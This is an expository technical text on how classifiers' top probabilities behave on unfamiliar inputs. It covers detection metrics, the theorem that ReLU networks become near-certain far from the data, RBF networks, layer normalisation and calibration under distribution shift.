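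The top probability can't fall below $1/K$, but it can fall below the largest class share. The cat classifier, whose largest class share is 0.9, could give a noise image probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It could also give the image 0.9 for horse. Its top probability would then equal the largest class share, but the prediction would be nothing like the class shares.

Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing all the probabilities with the OCS. For classifiers, they average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

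$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x_i) \log \frac{p_k(x_i)}{\pi_k}$$

One published measure is the KL divergence between a classifier's out-of-distribution predictions and the class shares. If the shares are 90% cat, 5% dog and 5% horse, the divergence is 0 for an input that gets 0.9 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and horse. It is 2.46 if the cat and horse probabilities are swapped, although the top probability is still 0.9. When classes are balanced, the divergence adds less information beyond the top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence from an even split as a detection score, and its results closely followed those of the top probability.

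### Two models with equal accuracy

Suppose that two models sort photographs into ten equally common classes. Both label 70% of a shifted test set of sketches correctly, and both have an MMC of 0.95 on held-out photographs. An evaluator then shows them images of random noise:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| MMC on held-out photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MMC on noise | 0.93 | 0.15 |
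| Fall | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Share of the way to the floor | 2% | 94% |

The last row divides the fall by the largest fall possible. With a floor of 0.10, that is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{MMC}(D_{\text{in}}) - \text{MMC}(D_{\text{out}})}{\text{MMC}(D_{\text{in}}) - \text{floor}}$$

This normalisation is an illustration, not an established measure. It helps compare classifiers with different numbers of classes, but it becomes unstable when the MMC on familiar inputs is near the floor. If that MMC were 0.15, a fall of 0.04 would count as 80% of the possible fall. Hendrycks and colleagues use a related rescaling for single probabilities, $(p - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, which turns an even split into 0 and certainty into 1. On that scale, the noise MMCs of the two models are 0.92 and 0.06.

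Hein and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one that also saw noise in training. Both mislabelled 8.87% of the held-out images, and their mean maximum confidences (MMCs) across all of them were 0.949 and 0.946. On noise, the ordinary network's MMC fell by 0.124 to 0.825, about 15% of the way to the floor of 0.100. The other network's MMC fell by 0.846, all the way to the floor. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different, the two MMCs were almost equal, at 0.764 and 0.761. A fall should therefore always be reported with the set of inputs that produced it.

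### Measures that use only the ranking

Evaluators can compute the AUROC from the same top probabilities. With ties counted as half, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(c(x_{\text{in}}) > c(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(c(x_{\text{in}}) = c(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

The AUROC depends only on the order of the top probabilities. If every photograph gets 0.99 and every noise image gets 0.97, the AUROC is a perfect 1, though the average fall is just 0.02. If every photograph gets 0.95, half the noise images get 0.10 and the other half get 0.99, the average fall is about 0.41, but the AUROC is only 0.5.

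In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the digit classifier whose top probability averaged 91% on noise still had an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits scored even higher. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average top probability of 77% on noise and an AUROC of 0.97. Either classifier could be used to filter out noise by setting a high threshold, but anyone who read its top probability as the chance of being right would be badly misled.

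An AUROC below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs usually get the higher top probability. Dey and colleagues found this for ordinary neural networks in five simulations, each with two classes of points inside a square and a wide band around it as the OOD region. The networks' AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.33, and their MMC in the band was close to 1, although it could have been as low as 0.5.

Papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which measures a filter at a single threshold. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 81.8% of the noise images passed. Hendrycks and colleagues reverse the definition by setting the threshold so that the filter catches 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly rejects.

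The two versions can give very different numbers. Take 100 photographs, of which 90 have a top probability of 0.9 and ten have 0.3, and 100 noise images that all have 0.5. A threshold that passes at least 95 photographs has to be 0.3 or lower, so it also passes all the noise, and the rate is 100% by the first definition. A threshold that rejects at least 95 noise images has to be above 0.5. Set just above 0.5, it rejects only the ten photographs at 0.3, so the rate is 10% by the second definition.

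A filter's usefulness depends on how common OOD inputs are, which affects neither AUROC nor this rate. Suppose ten in every 10,000 inputs are far from the training data, and the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. The filter then rejects about 500 familiar inputs to catch at most ten far ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on these proportions.

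Kong and colleagues object to AUROC because a model can score well on it while giving OOD inputs high top probabilities. Their alternative puts an upper limit on the threshold. For thresholds $\tau$ from near zero up to a limit such as 0.5, they flag every input with a top probability below $\tau$ and compute the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are OOD with the share of OOD inputs that get flagged. The final measure is the average over 50 thresholds:

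$$\text{NBAUCC} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} F_1\!\left(\frac{0.5 \, i}{50}\right)$$

If a text classifier's top probability is 0.9 on familiar documents and 0.6 on unfamiliar ones, its AUROC is 1, but it scores 0 on this measure because the thresholds only go up to 0.5 and no document falls below them. Like the fall in top probability, this measure therefore rewards low top probabilities. Both also depend on the scale of the logits.

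### Ways to move away from the training data

The simplest way to get a curve is to distort familiar inputs by increasing amounts, as Kang and colleagues did with rotated digits and noisy pictures of cars. This assumes that more distortion leaves less evidence for any class, which is not always true of rotation. An upside-down six looks like a nine, so a high top probability for "nine" would be reasonable. Noise can also create false evidence. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, an age-estimating network's predictions moved farther from its OCS instead of closer. They suspect the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

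The MMC also depends on the kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% on noise drawn from a normal distribution, but 83% on noise drawn from a uniform distribution. Hein and colleagues blurred their noise and stretched its contrast so that it had larger patches of light and dark, as photographs do. MMCs "on noise" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Unrelated datasets are closer to what a classifier might receive by mistake. Hein and colleagues showed several to an ordinary digit classifier:

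| Images | MMC | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out digits | 0.991 | – |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.170 |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 0.337 |
| Greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.499 |
| Noise | 0.463 | 0.528 |

The fall is larger for images that look less like digits, but the datasets' distances from the training data aren't measured, so the results are separate points rather than a curve. The method also assumes that the new images contain no evidence for any class. Letters break this assumption, because a handwritten O can look exactly like a zero. Hein and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes before using the rest as unfamiliar images for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

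Hein and colleagues also based a test on the scaling in their theorem, which multiplies every number in an input by a growing factor $\alpha$. They started from random noise and looked for the smallest factor at which the top probability reached 99.9%. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. The test assumes that very large inputs are meaningful, as they can be for sensor readings or sums of money. However, most of the enlarged noise inputs were no longer valid images.

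Instead of relying on the amount of distortion, an evaluator can measure how far the new inputs are from the training data. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, find the training example nearest to each new input and average the distances:

$$\text{1NN}(D_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{new}}} \; \min_{y \in D_{\text{train}}} \; d(x, y)$$

Here $M$ is the number of new inputs and $d$ is any measure of distance between two inputs. Friedman and Chowers made sets of artificial images at different distances from a training set and plotted the loss of accuracy against this average distance. The relation was roughly linear for many models, and they used its slope to measure robustness. An evaluator could plot MMC against the same distance.

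The result depends on the choice of $d$. Comparing images pixel by pixel, for example, can contradict what people see. If a white image contains a vertical black line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, while erasing it changes only 20. By this measure, the blank image is closer to the original than the image with the moved line.

Friedman and Chowers also define the intensity of a shift as the share of the new inputs' range that lies outside the training range. If training inputs lie between 0 and 10 and new inputs between 6 and 16, the intensity is 0.6. This works for mild shifts, but it cannot rank inputs far from the training data. New inputs between 11 and 21 and new inputs between 100 and 110 both have an intensity of 1, because both ranges lie entirely outside the training range.

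Kang and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to tell training images from new ones, using equal numbers of each. Its inputs were the internal features of a network already trained on ImageNet. Their OOD score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the new images being new. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For text, they used a language model in place of the ImageNet network.

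A high OOD score shows that the two sets differ, but the new inputs may still be easy to classify. Kang and colleagues give the example of a new set made up of training inputs that share one feature. If an evaluator picked out only the black cats, the score could be high even though the original classifier had seen plenty of black cats. The score also stops rising once the two sets can be told apart perfectly. If sketches and static are both easy to tell from photographs, both score close to 1, even though static looks much less like any of the classes.

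### Average and worst case

A low MMC on noise does not rule out individual noise images with a top probability near 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' count of images above 0.5 gives some idea of how common such cases are. Hein and colleagues went further and searched for them. They started from each noise image $x_i$ and changed its pixels to raise the top probability as far as possible, with no pixel value changing by more than $\epsilon$. The average of the results is

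$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|u - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; c(u)$$

where $u$ is an altered image. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ set to 0.3, they ran 200 steps of search for each image and compared three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Training | MMC on noise | MMC after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| With noise images | 0.100 | 0.985 |
| With noise images altered by a similar search | 0.100 | 0.112 |

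The last two networks have nearly the same MMC on noise. The altered images still looked like noise, but the network trained on plain noise gave its top class a probability close to 1 on them.

A search can show that a classifier makes confident mistakes, but it can't rule them out, because a better search might find some. Nguyen and colleagues' results for an ImageNet classifier depended on how the search program built its images. When it changed pixels independently, the median top probability over the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. When it built images from regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. An evaluator who had tried only the first method would have thought the classifier much harder to fool.

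The average fall is more relevant to accidents, such as a broken camera sending static, provided that the test noise resembles the camera's. The worst case is more relevant when someone may choose inputs to deceive the classifier. Kang and colleagues found that even the direction of the change can differ between the two. Their digit classifier's predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) as they rotated the digits. But its predictions on digits altered to cause errors were farther from the OCS than those on ordinary held-out digits, although the altered digits had the higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

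## Why can a network become more certain the farther an input lies?

Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces joined at corners. Along a straight path away from the training data, the corners eventually run out. The gaps between the logits then keep growing, and the softmax turns a large gap into near-certainty. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction for networks of this type.

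### Beyond the last corner

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the results through a simple function called the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input $x$, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B, in which the logit of B exceeds the logit of A by

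$$g(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 2.5\max(0, x - 2)$$

The first unit switches on at 0 and the second at 2. The gap is flat below 0, rises with a slope of 2 between 0 and 2, and then falls with a slope of 0.5:

| $x$ | −5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| Top probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.993 | >0.9999 |
| Prediction | tie | B | B | B | tie | A | A |

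If the training examples of class B lie between 1 and 2, the top probability at first falls as $x$ moves above them, as it should. But the line continues past a gap of zero, so the prediction switches to A and the top probability climbs towards 1. The earlier well-behaved rule, whose gap shrank as $8/x$, avoided this because its curve approaches zero without ever reaching it. A ReLU network can approximate that curve over any limited range, but its output is a straight line after the last corner.

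Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, show a similar pattern on artificial data with two classes. They trained a network to be unsure about unfamiliar examples. Its top probability dropped just outside the training data but was high again farther out.

### The proof

With many inputs, the corners become flat boundaries that divide the input space into regions. Within a region, each ReLU unit is always on or always off, so the network is an affine function, which multiplies the inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The same holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections, and max or average pooling, which are standard parts of image classifiers.

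Multiplying every number in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves the input along a ray that starts at the origin, which for images is usually the all-black picture. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

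In that last region, the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$, $a_k$ is a constant, and $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the sum of the weights times the inputs. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Its lead over another class $l$ is

$$\alpha \langle v_m - v_l, x \rangle + a_m - a_l$$

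Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the largest logit gives

$$p_m(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne m} e^{-(\text{lead over } l)}}$$

Every lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is large, so every exponential in the sum shrinks toward zero and the probability of class $m$ approaches 1.

For example, suppose that an input gets logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and that all the constants are zero. Multiplying the input by $\alpha$ then multiplies the logits by $\alpha$ too:

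| Factor | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10, 8, 5 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 40, 32, 20 | 0.9997 |

The order of the classes never changes, and the input contains no new evidence for any of them. Nonzero constants would change how large a factor is needed to reach a given probability, but not the limit.

The theorem covers "almost any" input because two classes could tie for the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Ties occur only on flat surfaces with no volume, so a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing one. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical rows of weights in any region. If cat and dog had the same row and scored higher than the other classes, the gap between them would stay constant, and the top probability would level off below 1. In the example with one input, this happens for negative $x$, where both units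 are off and the top probability stays at 0.5.

Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, except where its output is constant anyway. Identical rows in all the outermost regions would prevent the rise to 1, so an engineer might want them, but Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce them in training.

The argument holds for any starting point, not just the origin. A ray that starts at a training photograph also ends up in a single region, so moving away from the photograph in almost any direction eventually leads to near-certainty under the same kind of condition.

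### Why a fixed temperature does not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$, so it also divides every lead by $T$. A lead that grows without limit still does so after this division. In the example above, a temperature of 10 makes the top probability reach 0.9997 at a factor of 400 instead of 40. To keep the top probability from approaching 1, the temperature would have to grow along with the input.

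Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, multiplied images of random noise by 2,000 and gave them to ReLU networks. They report the MMC before and after temperature scaling:

| Training images | MMC on held-out images | MMC on enlarged noise | The same, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
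| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

Without temperature scaling, the top probability rises for all four networks, by 0.18 for CIFAR-100. The AUROC is between 0.001 and 0.119, so a filter that rejects inputs with a low top probability would mostly reject real images and let the noise through.

### When only one input grows

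An input's features rarely all grow together in practice, but a single feature can often grow alone. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that enlarging one feature is enough to drive the top probability to 1. This holds if, in the last region the input enters, every weight is nonzero and the growing feature has a different weight for each class.

Time is a feature of this kind. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict whether a person is healthy, is mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, its date and the person's earlier results. They describe someone with records from 2005 to 2008 and a new scan from 2025. The scan may look like many others, but its date is 17 years after the person's last record, and an ordinary network may put nearly all its probability on one diagnosis.

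Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to this case. The scan's contribution to the first layer doesn't change as time grows, so they treat it as part of that layer's constants. This leaves a ReLU network whose only input is time, and the original theorem applies to that network. The classes must still give time different weights, as in Ulmer and Cinà's conditions. If the network didn't use the date, it would give a scan the same probabilities in 2025 as in 2008.

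Ulmer and Cinà point out that their conditions do not hold when the boundary between two classes runs parallel to the growing feature, because changing that feature then moves the input no closer to either class. On their artificial two-feature data, only about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in regions with a zero weight.

They also studied groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, and proved that under similar conditions the usual measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values far from the data. Suppose that far out in some direction, three of five networks become certain of class A and two of class B. The average probability of A approaches 0.6 and stays close to it however much farther the input moves. If all five become certain of A, the average approaches 1.

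### Activations other than the ReLU

The theorem doesn't directly cover networks with smooth activations, such as the GELU, which is common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. The GELU multiplies a number $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The result is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $t$ is large and negative, so the GELU closely resembles the ReLU far from zero.

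A single GELU unit therefore grows in one direction and levels off in the other, but a network of these units can grow in both. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. Fourteen of them grew without limit in both directions, because some of their units grew to the right and others to the left. In the remaining network, every unit grew to the right, so the network's output levelled off on the left.

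These networks predicted a number rather than a class. A classifier calculates its logits in much the same way, so they should grow too, though certainty also requires the gaps between them to grow. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. The network's prediction levelled off on both sides, near 20 and 23. If a classifier's logits level off in this way, its top probability cannot keep rising toward 1, though it may still settle close to it.

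### What changes when inputs are bounded

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. If the brightest pixel in a picture has a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying the picture by more than 1.25 would push that pixel past the maximum.

In their scaling test on random noise, ordinary networks reached a top probability of 99.9% at very different factors. In a second test, they forced the enlarged images back into the valid range and counted how many still had a top probability above 95%:

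| Training images | Median factor for 99.9% | Above 95% after return to the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The digit network became nearly certain after a small step outside the valid range. Training on specially altered noise raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, which delayed the effect but did not remove it.

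The second test shows that limiting the pixel values does not by itself prevent high confidence. In this test, every value above 1 is set to 1. When noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 is multiplied by 8.1, about 88% of the values become 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker or coloured specks. The network is nearly always confident about such pictures, although they contain no airplane or truck.

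The theorem can't explain this result, because the altered images no longer lie on the original rays. Within a limited range of inputs, a network may have many corners, and its top probability can rise, fall or do both. Kang and colleagues found that the top probability often falls on unfamiliar images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only after the last corner.

### A classifier that responds to distance

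Certainty far from the data is a property of particular kinds of network. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function (RBF) networks. The logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training examples, $w_{kl}$ is the weight of example $l$ for class $k$, and $\|x - x_l\|$ is the distance between the input and the example. Each example's influence decreases with distance, and a larger $\gamma$ makes it decrease faster.

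Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the examples, and let $A$ be the largest of these sums. No exponential in the formula exceeds $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. As $r$ grows, this limit shrinks to zero, and equal logits give every class the same probability. The theorem turns this into a distance. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

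$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$, $K = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $\ln(10/0.0953)$, or about 4.65, so the required distance is about 2.2. Any input at least that far from every training example gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 for each class. Raising $A$ to 1,000 increases the distance only to about 3.0, but lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 instead increases it to about 21.6.

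The probabilities become even because the formula has no constant terms. If each class had a constant $b_k$, the logits would approach those constants far from the training data. Setting each $b_k$ to the logarithm of that class's share of the training data would make the probabilities approach the class shares, which are the optimal constant solution for unbalanced classes.

The theorem doesn't show that an RBF network classifies familiar inputs well. Hein and colleagues described getting a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

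### Layer normalisation

Many current networks contain a step that stops their logits from growing forever. Layer normalisation takes the values $z_1, \dots, z_d$ that a layer produces for one input, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Normalising the values 1, 2 and 6 gives −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Normalising 100, 200 and 600 gives the same three numbers, so the step removes the values' overall size. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes normalisation layers as part of virtually all modern networks, and layer normalisation as especially popular in transformers.

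Rashid and colleagues point out that a classifier's top probability can approach 1 only if the leading logit's gap over every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents this if the whole signal passes through it, because the values after it are bounded, and so are the logits. Batch normalisation does not. It normally uses averages stored during training, so for a new input it only subtracts and divides by fixed numbers, and a very large input stays very large.

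For any one finite network, layer normalisation can limit the logits, but the limit depends on the weights and could be enormous. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, looked for a limit that follows from training. They studied networks that predict a single number, trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. They let the layer width go to infinity and averaged the output over the random starting weights.

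In this setting, a function called the neural tangent kernel determines the trained network's predictions. The kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how strongly a small training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. For a new input $x$, the average prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X) \, \Theta(X, X)^{-1} \, y$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $y$ their target values. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. For fully connected networks without layer normalisation, with ReLU or similar activations, the kernel can grow with the size of $x$. Ziomek and colleagues proved that some training sets then lead to predictions of unlimited size.

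With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, they proved that $\Theta(x, x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$. A standard inequality then limits the prediction for every possible input:

$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]| \le \max_i |y_i| \, \sqrt{\frac{n C}{\lambda}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Theta(X, X)$, which is close to zero when some training inputs are nearly interchangeable. The paper's formula puts the largest target inside the square root, which can't hold in general because doubling every target doubles the prediction. The limit is finite in either form, but it can be loose. With targets of ±1, 100 examples, $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the limit on predictions is 100.

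Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks on points from a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the predictions continued in a straight line without layer normalisation but soon levelled off with it. The position of the normalisation made little difference. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training set, layer normalisation raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 31% to 50%.

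The proof doesn't carry over directly to classifiers. Large outputs of opposite sign can cancel out when averaged over starting weights, and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which can keep falling as the logits grow. The guarantee also depends on which network gradient descent finds, because Ziomek and colleagues show that no single limit covers every network with layer normalisation that minimises the training loss.

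Even a firm limit on the logits would not make the top probability low. If no class can lead another by more than $M$, then

$$c(x) \le \frac{1}{1 + (K - 1)e^{-M}}$$

If no two logits can differ by more than $M$, the top probability with ten classes can reach 0.45 when $M$ is 2, 0.94 when $M$ is 5, and 0.9996 when $M$ is 10. When layer normalisation comes early in the network, enlarging an input eventually stops changing the values that later layers receive. The top probability then settles at a level that could be 0.2 or 0.99.

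Lowering $M$ wouldn't make the top probability lower for distant inputs than for familiar ones either, because the same limit applies to both. With ten classes, $M$ would have to be about 0.46 to guarantee that noise gets a top probability of at most 0.15, and a clear photograph of a cat could then get no more than 0.15.

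## What happens to the top probability in trained networks?

The theorem on ReLU networks concerns inputs that grow without limit. Noise images, sketches and unrelated photographs normally stay within the range of valid pixel values, so researchers have to test how trained networks respond to them. In most experiments the top probability falls on unfamiliar inputs but stays well above its floor. The most detailed measurements date from 2016 to 2023 and come from networks much smaller than today's largest.

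### Lower than usual, but still high

Hendrycks and Gimpel published some of the first averages in 2016. Their digit classifier was a small network with three layers of 256 units. Its average top probability of 91% on random noise was even higher than the 86% it averaged on the real digits that it got wrong. But most real digits scored higher still, and the same combination appeared in other tasks:

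| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | MMC on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| News stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 0.47 | 0.95 |
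| Parts of speech in a newspaper | Tweets | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Parts of speech in a newspaper | Blogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Every AUROC is above 0.5, so familiar inputs usually got the higher top probability. But the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both averaged 0.77 on noise, far above their floors of 0.10 and 0.01. The film-review classifier came fairly close to its floor of 0.5, since it had only two classes. Separation was worst for the blogs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the blogs' style is unusually close to newspaper text, so a high top probability may be partly justified.

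### Accuracy falls faster than the top probability

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues increased the shift in steps. They rotated handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees, 15 degrees at a time. They also distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They used a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

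Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into buckets by top probability and compares the average top probability in each bucket with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s) \big|$$

Here $B_s$ is a bucket, $|B_s|$ is the number of predictions in it, and $N$ is the total number. The error grew with the strength of the distortion. Across all the distorted versions of each dataset, the quartiles were:

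| Network | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature-scaled | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature-scaled | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |

On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the ordinary network's top probability was off by about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling helped on these images, but the error still rose steeply under strong distortion because Ovadia and colleagues had chosen the temperature using undistorted images. They also tested data about clicks on online advertisements, simulating a shift by replacing some entries at random. On that data, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. Doubling the number of filters in the image networks did not improve calibration under medium or strong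 distortion.

Snoek and Nado (2020), two members of the team, concluded in a blog post with the same title that the models were not becoming less sure as the shift grew, but were becoming confidently wrong. The calibration error supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. For any set of labelled inputs,

$$\text{MMC} - \text{accuracy} \le \text{ECE}$$

and the two sides are equal if the network is overconfident in every bucket. The error therefore grows whenever accuracy drops faster than the MMC, even if the MMC drops too. Here is an invented example of a network that is overconfident throughout:

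| Distortion | None | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| MMC | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

This network does become less sure, with a fall of 0.20 under strong distortion, but its accuracy drops by 0.42.

Calibration error can't be computed without correct labels, which inputs from outside the known classes don't have, so Ovadia and colleagues looked at how the probabilities were distributed. Most of their digit classifiers gave high top probabilities to printed letters. A recurrent network trained to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics did better. With most methods, its probabilities were spread most evenly on unrelated sentences, less evenly on posts about ten other topics, and least evenly on held-out posts about the original topics. Classifiers of DNA sequences did worse. They were trained on ten classes of bacteria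 and tested on a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with a top probability of at least 0.9 were right.

### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues asked where a network's predictions go as its inputs become less familiar. Their hypothesis was that predictions approach the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best single answer for someone who can't see the input. They call this "reversion to the OCS" and tested it on eight datasets:

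| Training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distorted versions |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Sketches, and images in other artistic styles |
| Product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| 17 classes of living things | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| 26 classes of non-living things | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
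| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |

The image networks had standard convolutional designs. For the reviews, Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compact language model based on the transformer.

They trained with three losses, each of which has its own OCS. Under cross-entropy, it is the class shares. Under squared error, which they used for networks that estimate the reward for each possible answer, it is the average reward. The third loss is for networks that predict a number $y$, such as an age, as a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

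$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Its OCS is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels. If the people in the training photographs were 20, 40 and 60 years old, the best constant answer would be an age of 40 with a standard deviation of about 16.

Kang and colleagues measured the average distance between the predictions and the OCS on each test set and plotted it against the OOD score, which measures how easily a separate classifier can tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Predictions were generally closer to the OCS on test sets with higher scores. The trend held for all three losses, for images and text, and for artificial and natural shifts.

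The networks trained with the third loss predicted a larger standard deviation on unfamiliar inputs, so their outputs were not all shrinking towards zero. This rules out the simpler explanation that outputs merely shrink, which would also give a classifier even probabilities, the OCS when the classes are balanced.

For classifiers, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the class shares. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the nine losing classes share the remaining probability equally. The divergence is then 2.30 when the top probability is 1, 0.63 when it is 0.55 and 0.04 when it is 0.19. A network's predictions can therefore move a long way towards the OCS while the top probability stays far above its minimum of 0.10.

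The result is also compatible with the calibration errors if the top probability falls more slowly than accuracy. Both teams tested 20-layer residual networks on the same collection of distorted CIFAR-10 images. One found that predictions moved closer to the class shares, and the other found that they became increasingly overconfident.

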